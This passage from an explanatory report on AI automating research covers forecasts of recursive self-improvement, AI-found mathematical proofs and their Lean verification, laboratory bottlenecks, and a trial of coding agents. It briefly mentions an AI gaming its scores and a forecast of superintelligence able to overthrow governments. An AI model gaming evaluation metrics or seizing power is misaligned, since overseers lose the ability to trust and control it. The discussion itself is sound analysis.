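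I find another problem more worrying for that view, and Forethought acknowledges it. Some ideas help only in large models. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind most language models, as an example. AI researchers with small experiment budgets could miss such ideas. In its essay on data, Forethought says that if algorithms would improve half as fast with training compute held constant, r would also be half as large. Halving Tadepalli's 1.07 would put it far below the threshold.

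Over several years, compute could grow, because better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips. That version of the loop would be slower because it depends on factories, power plants and construction, and people would remain technically necessary until machines could do that work too.

### Whether good judgment resists automation

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the ability to pick good problems, notice which odd results matter and know when to give up. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, argues that taste is now the main bottleneck, because AI speeds up data analysis and writing far more than choosing questions. The essay borrows a comparison from Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, who liken an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a skilled person's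 work. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because the remaining improvements were beyond its ability.

This weakness plausibly exists because, as Forethought notes, AI companies have abundant code to train on but much less data that demonstrates good research taste. Companies can work on this, for instance by recording how their own researchers work, and AI can do more of the research as models improve. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's R&D work in February 2026 and 26% by August, and leading a project presumably takes some judgment.

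In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research needs less taste than people think. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved one of the field's most famous problems without that ability. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a training method works, so testing thousands of possibilities is more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

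Patel's example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Other researchers had already identified attention, its key component, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. But the example also supports the other side, because if the parts were available for two years and nobody put them together, recognizing the right combination may have been the hard part.

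The commenter Cindy Wu objected that defining a score an AI cannot game is much harder than raising one. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that AI research has many good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also describes a study in which better data explained more than better model designs did of the progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Most of the gains came from filtering data and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without experts from other fields.

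These measures would let AI do a great deal of research without asking anyone. But it would still need judgment to decide what to do when the measures disagree, and which of a thousand promising small results to test with much more compute. An agent with poor judgment can compensate by trying more things, as Karpathy's did, but only if it has enough compute. Good human researchers are therefore more valuable when compute is scarce. An AI with better judgment than any person would make limited compute less of a constraint and remove the main reason to keep people choosing experiments.

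### Why forecasts differ

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave different forecasts for automation in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects superintelligence the same year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's timeline was much longer in 2025, when Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that artificial general intelligence was three decades away.

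Their probabilities are closer than those dates suggest. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively on roughly fixed compute and data within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil says this is probably their biggest disagreement. Kokotajlo has to assume that r in the idea-production equation is above 1 and that compute doesn't become a tight limit until software has improved enormously. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make both assumptions likely, though he does not claim to know that either is false.

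They also differ on what automated research would achieve. Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 for much the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could fail if AI got rapidly better at improving algorithms while its other skills lagged for lack of data. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, gives a shorter forecast in Patel's 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*. He sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year.

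An older survey suggests that agreement about what AI can do would settle part of the dispute. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked eight experts and ten skilled generalist forecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the generalists' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. The sample was small, and the answers predate the evidence from 2026.

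### Whether researchers would be replaced first

If AI research is unusually easy to automate, researchers could become unnecessary while most other people still have jobs. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this order is unlikely, because a researcher's whole job takes such a wide range of skills that an AI able to do it could do most other jobs too. Epoch AI judged that only six of 14 tasks O*NET lists for medical scientists require abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

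Epoch AI adds that companies have more to gain from automating ordinary work than from automating research. It attributes only about 20% of US labor productivity growth since 1988 to R&D, and estimates that the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

The argument is more convincing for medicine than for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Events since 2025 also suggest that AI can get very good at some kinds of research before it can do ordinary jobs. Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor. However, Epoch AI's claim was about automating an AI researcher's whole job, which AI has not yet done. If the last part to be automated is judgment about vague goals and conflicting evidence, an AI with that judgment could probably do most other desk jobs too.

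Even then, people might not leave research at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do at the same cost as people from research that AI actually does, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is more plausible for nurses and electricians than for AI researchers, whose employers build the systems that could replace them and can start using those systems the same day.

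## What people still do in mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and computers can check its results, so it is a good test of how far the human role in research can shrink. Mathematical research involves choosing a problem, finding a proof, checking it, explaining it and judging its importance. During 2026, AI took over much of the work of finding proofs and a growing share of the checking.

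In February, an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of answers to such problems as hard to establish without expert review. By September, a newer model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, less than a month after its training began. The model's pace surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

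### Finding proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. In August, an unreleased Claude model raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the line, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. In October, OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with Claude. He said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

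On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. People did very little of the work after picking the problems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

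The average result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $10,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. A mathematician can spend years on such a problem without making progress.

The same month, Claude overturned two basic assumptions in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Textbook methods take time proportional to n² for n numbers and n³ for n points, and computer scientists had built a theory on the assumption that nobody could lower those exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) use an algorithm that Claude discovered to lower them to 1.9992 and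 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

Both problems reduce to calculating selected entries in the product of two large matrices. Fast matrix multiplication methods normally calculate every entry. Claude's algorithm starts from a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the steps that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

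People had done a lot of the groundwork. Over the years, researchers had found ways to convert one problem into another, mostly to argue that if one was hard, the other must be too. These conversions turned Claude's one algorithm into faster methods for many other problems, such as measuring how much two tree-structured documents differ.

In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator transforms such a space without stretching any vector beyond a fixed multiple of its length. The question was whether every such operator maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed one that does not. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, notes that the paper is five pages long.

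| Result | Who chose the problem | Who found the proof | Who checked it | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More zeta zeros on the line (August) | Anthropic employee, who set a harder problem | Claude | Claude, with a proof checker | Claude; staff wrote a shorter note |
| OpenAI's manuscripts (October) | OpenAI, from existing open problems | OpenAI's model | A proof checker for under half; readers for the rest | Mostly the model |
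| 3SUM and shortest paths (October) | Computer scientists, decades earlier | Claude | Claude, with a proof checker; the two authors | The two authors |
| Invariant subspaces (December) | Mathematicians, decades earlier | Claude | Anthropic's researchers, a proof checker and outside auditors | Claude, with help from researchers |

People are no longer technically necessary for finding many important proofs. They may still be necessary for the 91% of problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress, although people had not solved those open problems either.

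### What a proof checker guarantees

Most of these proofs were checked in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write both theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that users can export a proof and have it checked independently, so they do not have to trust the much larger software that helped write it. A reader who trusts the kernel can accept a theorem without following its proof.

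Mathematicians wanted assurance that their proofs were correct long before AI wrote proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tom Hales used a proof checker to convince others of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that one of his proofs was right.

Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that one "sorry" lets through everything built on it. An author can also weaken the guarantee by adding axioms that assume too much. Software can easily detect both problems. For the invariant subspace proof, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found no missing steps and only Lean's standard axioms. The auditors also ran the proof through three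 separate kernels, so it is very unlikely that a bug in one of them let a mistake through.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone forgot to exclude zero, a machine could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel would accept the proof. A similar mistake was possible with the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not make sense, so a formal statement about Banach spaces would have led to a correct proof of an old result. Go Check Yourself unfolded every definition to confirm that the statement was about Hilbert spaces.

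This leaves people with much less to read. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. An expert could check those lines in minutes. But four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

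Most of the manuscripts had no formal proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 out of 719, or about 42%. A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, and OpenAI withdrew all three the day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker would have rejected the bad step. Fourteen other papers needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics, but errors can spread further when hundreds of new papers cite each other. For example, the model's proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release.

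The unchecked share may shrink quickly, because AI also translates proofs into Lean. According to an account on skybrian-links, evidently by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, formalizing one large body of number theory seemed a fantasy in 2025. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of another recent result, a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Some of the code was horrible, but it worked. The company Axiom has even automated the translation of the problem itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In that case, a person still has good reason to read the formal statement, because the same model wrote it and is trying to prove it.

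### Explaining proofs

A proof can be correct even though no one understands why the theorem is true. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified Scholze's proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is."

People did much of the explaining in the 3SUM case. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand Claude's algorithm, then simplified and strengthened it and looked for further consequences. A shorter treatment by someone else, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month. People and the model together prepared the manuscripts for an earlier set of ten results in August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

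However, AI can also explain mathematics. For its August result on zeta zeros, Claude wrote the paper, an account of how it found the proof, and a later revision to make the argument clearer. Anthropic (2026) also published a shorter version by its staff, so people could still improve on Claude's exposition, but it looks like better models could close this gap.

The time it takes people to understand a proof is harder to reduce. If a specialist needed a week to read each of OpenAI's manuscripts, reading them all would take about 14 years. Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge about the release, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal." OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Human understanding is now a bottleneck if the aim is for mathematicians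 to know why theorems are true, but AI can keep proving theorems without it.

### Choosing problems and judging results

So far, people have mostly told AI what to work on. The August result on zeta zeros came after an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. The employee chose the area, and Claude found what it could prove there, but only after some encouraging prompts. It is hard to say how much people's guidance mattered for OpenAI's October release, because the company published the prompts for only ten proofs.

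In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. The work led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. They became more useful when Schwartz worked with specialists, who steered the toolkit toward questions that mattered in their fields.

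In an earlier project, Schwartz used Claude to produce a physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper took more than 110 drafts, and Claude's work was sloppy enough that Schwartz needed expert knowledge to judge its accuracy. The specialists in the later project had a different job because the calculations were often already right. Both accounts describe Claude's weaknesses plainly even though Anthropic published them, but they report one physicist's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

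The 3SUM result illustrates why correctness is a poor guide to importance. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by only about 1%, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Computer scientists care about the result because many of them thought any such improvement was impossible and had used that belief to explain why dozens of other problems were hard.

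*About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort the open problems in its benchmark by significance. Leech and colleagues instead use a list of the 500 most important open problems as judged by AIs, and count 90 of them among the problems in OpenAI's release. Mathematicians' opinions carry more authority at present, partly because importance depends on what mathematicians want to know.

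### Whether these tasks will stay human

Many mathematicians expect to keep choosing problems and understanding results. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the computer scientist who created Lean, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs a project while others fill in the gaps. He was describing human collaborators, but AI agents could also fill the gaps. Constantin reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the classic case for this view, argues that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding and that theorems are only a means to it.

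Others have long expected people to have a smaller role. In *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000), Timothy Gowers imagined that mathematicians would eventually do little more than operate theorem-proving machines and find applications for them. After proving the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge wrote that it was natural to feel "that this is an end", though he believed it was also the beginning of something far greater across science.

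Choosing problems seems the less likely of the two to remain human work. It requires predicting which questions will be fruitful, and AI companies could train models on the long record of which past questions were. Schwartz's experience suggests that models were still poor at this in 2026, but they had also been poor at research-level proofs not long before.

Nobody can delegate understanding. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true has to think it through, however good the explanation. That gives people a reason to keep doing mathematics, much as sport needs human athletes, but it doesn't make them technically necessary for producing theorems.

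## Why laboratories and data collection still need people

However well an AI system reasons, it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has taken. A mathematician can settle a question with a proof that a computer checks, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug slows scarring of the lungs has to give it to people with scarred lungs and measure how well they breathe.

In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use AI across an empirical project, from the question through data and analysis to publication. All three companies sell AI, and their studies draw largely on usage records from their own products. These records are good evidence of where scientists find AI useful, but much weaker evidence of how much it speeds up science. Anthropic also ran a randomized trial, which comes closer to measuring the speedup.

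### More ideas than scientists can test

AI has made it easy to come up with things to investigate. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan that OpenAI offers to researchers. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked ChatGPT to propose one, while those working on a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

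*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most political scientists would probably fail this test too. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

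Testing ideas takes longer than generating them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Peter Hall) reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

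A backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't necessarily hold science back. If AI suggests 1,000 hypotheses to a laboratory that can test 20, most of the other 980 may not deserve a test. The backlog slows research when good ideas wait behind bad ones, so the laboratory gains more from help ranking its ideas than from another thousand. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, presents validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

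### Where scientists use AI and where they don't

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) is based on 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. A language model labeled each session with a scientific field and a task, and the researchers compared each task's share of sessions with its share of scientists' research time:

| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
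|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analyzing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Scientists spend about as much time gathering data as analyzing them, but they use Claude three to four times as often for analysis. The gap is widest where someone has to collect the data physically, as with clinical and biochemical measurements. Scientists may use Claude a lot to gather data already online. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), scientists Anthropic surveyed rated data gathering and coming up with ideas as more important to their results than analysis.

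The labels are imperfect. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the language model chose the right task for 69% of 5,000 artificial test sessions and the right field for 83%. The main patterns barely changed when the researchers kept only the sessions the model had labeled with confidence. More importantly, the table cannot show how much of the work AI does, because a session can save a scientist a minute or a week. The sample also comes only from personal accounts, which may differ from those that universities and companies pay for.

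Data collection can depend on people even when it involves no laboratory. An AI agent can download public statistics, but a health ministry may release confidential records only to researchers it has approved. A survey would still need people to answer it even if machines designed it, sent it out and analyzed the replies, though few respondents would earn a living from it.

### Time saved and time spent checking

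The scientists in Google's survey reported saving an average of almost seven hours a week with AI, and they put most of that time into more research. Doing 40 hours of work in 33 is a speedup of about 1.2 times. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first trial with software developers.

Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Peter Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking has a little over five left.

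Liao and colleagues also measured how often scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise an answer. On average, scientists did so for about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. They may not have accepted the other answers, since a scientist can check an answer without telling ChatGPT, or ignore it. The follow-up rate therefore shows that scientists are still involved in much of the work, but not how often the answers were good enough to use.

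Most requests are also for small tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports that in the summer of 2026, nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest users in each field were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% of requests from everyone else.

Data analysis is the stage of research that coding agents come closest to doing alone, but they still make mistakes that are hard to notice. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots on statistical programming. Agents eliminated almost all the failures in which the program crashed or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it ran normally and produced a wrong number.

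### A randomized trial of coding agents

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI speeds up whole projects. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that the researchers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada, starting in March 2026. They followed the 248 who already used coding agents as a separate group. Of the other 960, they randomly chose 400 to receive two free months of a paid plan that includes Claude Code and used the remaining 560 as a control group. About 80% of each group answered the final survey six months later. The researchers registered their outcome measures in advance, so they could not pick favorable ones afterwards.

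Free access changed how people worked:

| | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to clean data | 34% | 25% |
| Used AI for analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Used AI for robustness checks | 39% | 28% |
| Paid for the plan after the free months | 31% | 14% |

The researchers with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, but the confidence interval runs from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, so the true effect could easily be zero. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the two groups' papers about the same on six aspects of quality.

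The simplest explanation is that something other than coding limited the number of papers. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, a Korean news report, identifies getting data and writing as the bottlenecks. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网's *Anthropic 최신研究：AI 救不起科研？* reports that 55% of the researchers with free access said agents had made their work faster or coding easier, but only 6% said they had gained time to think or write. The group showed no clear shift from coding to reading and writing, and many seem to have responded to easier coding by doing more of it.

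The extra projects were also few in absolute terms. 雷峰网 reports that free access led people to use the tools for about 0.9 more hours a day. Anthropic's researchers estimated that three more hours a day would produce about one more project in six months. At that rate, each person started about 0.3 extra projects, or roughly 120 across all 400 researchers. Since that was a 14% increase, the control group must have started about two each.

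If researchers keep starting 14% more projects without finishing more, unfinished work will pile up until they abandon some of it. That could still be useful, because a researcher who can easily try eight ideas instead of seven can drop the worst one. The papers could then get better even if their number stayed the same. The quality scores don't show an improvement yet, but most of the extra projects had probably not become papers when Claude graded the papers.

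### What six months can and cannot show

Many of the papers submitted during the trial must have begun before it, so the trial mainly tested whether coding agents help people finish projects already under way. The agents could have helped, since researchers with free access used AI more often for robustness checks, which come late in a project. The upper end of the confidence interval makes a large immediate effect, such as a doubling of papers, very unlikely.

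The interval for papers extends to 14.5%, so papers could have risen by 14%, as projects did. The results therefore do not show that papers rose less than projects. Headlines that contrast more projects with no more papers overstate how certain the difference is.

The trial also compared people who received free access with people who did not but could still use AI. Among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. On the three tasks in the table, AI use differed by only 7 to 11 percentage points between the trial's two groups. Free access lasted only two of the six months. The effect of going from no AI to constant use is therefore probably larger than the effect the trial measured.

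However, researchers reported their own projects, and starting a project may mean less when an agent can produce a first analysis in an afternoon. Some of the 14% could be ideas that people would once have rejected after a few minutes' thought.

The 248 early adopters started 24% more projects than the control group and posted 27% more papers, and Claude rated their work 0.28 standard deviations higher. But they chose to use AI rather than being assigned to it, so they may have been more productive to begin with. They also used AI for more of each project, including organizing material, writing and revising. The other researchers might get similar results once they learned to do the same, but that could take longer than two months.

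A longer follow-up could show whether the extra projects turn into papers. But its results would get harder to interpret each month as more of the control group started using agents. METR had a similar problem when developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### How much more research AI could produce

Anthropic's study of research sessions uses an economic model to estimate how much AI could increase scientists' research output. In statistics and computer science, output roughly doubles if scientists make full use of AI's current abilities, and rises as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI does every non-physical step. The gains are smaller in biology and chemistry, where laboratory work limits them, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The study presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

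The current gain is only about twofold because AI still cannot do many steps well, even in fields where all the work happens on a computer. Scientists have to do those steps themselves for each new result. In the second scenario, they only have to do the physical steps, and a statistician has very few of those.

The bottleneck formula for workers who move to the remaining tasks shows how strongly the physical share of work affects output. The following simple figures, which are separate from Anthropic's model, illustrate how much output rises when AI does all the non-physical work for free. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between physical and other work.

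| Physical share of research | Gain with σ close to 0 | Gain with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 16 times | 256 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

A field in which half the work is physical gains only two- to fourfold, even with perfect AI for the other half. The gains would be smaller at first, while former data analysts learned laboratory work and waited for equipment.

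The trial suggests that even the twofold gain could take a while. Six months after 400 social scientists received a leading coding agent, their output of papers had not come close to doubling. Social scientists are not statisticians, but they do much of their work on computers. AI may have abilities that researchers have not yet learned to use, or the model may underestimate the steps that still need people.

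Scientists could also stay employed after machines took over their research, since a university might still pay a professor for other duties. In the dataset behind Anthropic's study, teaching, peer review and other non-research duties take up 63.4% of researchers' working time.

### What robots can take over

Robots could do some of the physical work. In a robotic laboratory, machines mix, heat and measure samples, and software can use the results to choose the next experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built fully virtual automated laboratories, told Peter Hall that physical ones are "still fairly limited in the kinds of experiments that can be automated". Most of those experiments are in chemistry, and work with animals is much harder to automate. Robotic laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials create safety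 risks that software does not.

Chemistry is a natural place to start automating laboratory work because many experiments repeat the same few movements with powders and liquids. A robot working with animals would have to handle far more variety, since animals move, fall ill and differ from one another. Someone also has to stock a robotic laboratory and repair it when a tube blocks or a sample spills. A few such jobs could limit how much the whole laboratory produces, just as one human inspector could hold up production in a robot factory.

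Even a perfect robot would increase the number of experiments more than it would speed up each one. Suppose a biologist needs a million cells grown from a single cell, and the cells divide once a day. That takes 20 days, whoever looks after them. A robot could tend 1,000 dishes at once and produce 1,000 results on day 20, but it couldn't produce any of them sooner.

The wait for results matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Karpathy's coding agent improved a small language model by running 700 experiments in two days. If each experiment took 20 days and they had to run one after another, 700 would take 38 years. Much of AI's advantage in computational research comes from rapid trial and error, which isn't possible with living cells.

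Better predictions could reduce the number of rounds of experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can save biologists from determining some of those shapes by experiment. But a biologist still has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does there. Models of larger and more complex systems also need training data that is hard to get, much of which has to come from laboratories.

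### Delays that more labor would not remove

Drug development has some of the longest delays. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and on September 9, 2026, gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

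AI could speed up some parts of a trial like this, but others would take time even if no human labor were involved:

| Cause of delay | What machines could change |
|---|---|
| Preparing and measuring samples | Most of it, for standard procedures |
| Growing cells or raising animals | The number of rounds, but not how long each takes |
| Finding patients | The search, but patients still have to exist and agree to take part |
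| Following patients | Little, unless an early measurement reliably predicts later health |
| Regulatory review | Much of the paperwork, if the regulator allows it |

Suppose approval takes three and a half years, including the year of follow-up for each patient that is common in trials for this disease. By the logic of Amdahl's law, eliminating every other delay would make the process three and a half times as fast. To go faster, researchers would need a good substitute for the year of observation. A blood test that predicted lung function a year later might do, but they would first have to follow patients long enough to show that the test works.

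Slow progress in medicine would be poor evidence that the field still needed human scientists, because patients' lungs would change at the same pace even if robots did all the work in a hospital. Drug trials do need human patients to take the drug and have their health measured.

Governments can shorten the delay caused by regulation, but not the time a disease takes to progress. Weaker rules would bring drugs to patients sooner, but more of those drugs would be useless or harmful. Better AI predictions could improve this trade-off if they proved reliable enough for regulators to accept less evidence from patients.

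### Whether AI mainly adds to scientists' judgment

Economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl think AI will mostly make human scientists more productive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a book chapter with the same title as Google's study, divide research into four stages: finding a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. In their model, a scientist's productivity is the product of the productivity at each stage:

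ω = α × β × γ × δ.

If any one of these is close to zero, so is their product, which is why any stage can become a bottleneck. But the formula also implies that making one stage ten times as productive makes research ten times as productive, even if the other stages don't improve. That seems too optimistic for a laboratory where AI produces ten times as many ideas but people don't have time to test them.

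The formula is more convincing when AI improves the quality of what gets tested. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year and 2% of them work. If AI designs better molecules, so that 10% work, the laboratory makes ten discoveries a year instead of two with the same people and equipment. AI can therefore ease a laboratory bottleneck without doing any laboratory work. In this example the gain cannot exceed 50-fold, because every test would then succeed.

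Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most where it has plenty of data to learn from. Where data are scarce, they think scientists will still need judgment to guess at causes, draw analogies and weigh conflicting goals. They also expect better AI to raise productivity more when a larger share of scientists know how to use it well. The early adopters' results in Anthropic's trial are consistent with this but could have other explanations.

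In their chapter, Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that human judgment will still be needed. They treat judgment as hard for AI for about ten years and do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Hall and Myers found that AI mostly failed to choose better questions than a leading scholar, but it was already better at designing studies, which also takes judgment. It seems doubtful that the other kinds of judgment will stay hard for AI for ten years.

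If AI does learn to choose good questions and experiments, the people who direct research could become technically unnecessary before those who do the physical work. A laboratory might need its technicians for longer than its lead scientist, especially if it works with animals.

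## How much paid work has been automated

Office work should be easier to automate than laboratory science because most of it is already done on a computer. Researchers have measured how much of it has been automated in four ways, and AI seems to have automated most office work or hardly any of it, depending on the measure. Tests on sample tasks show whether AI can do a piece of work once someone has prepared it, while tests on whole projects show whether it can deliver something a client would accept. Usage records show what work people give to AI but not whether they lost any work as a result, and employment data show who has a job but not why.

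### Sample tasks

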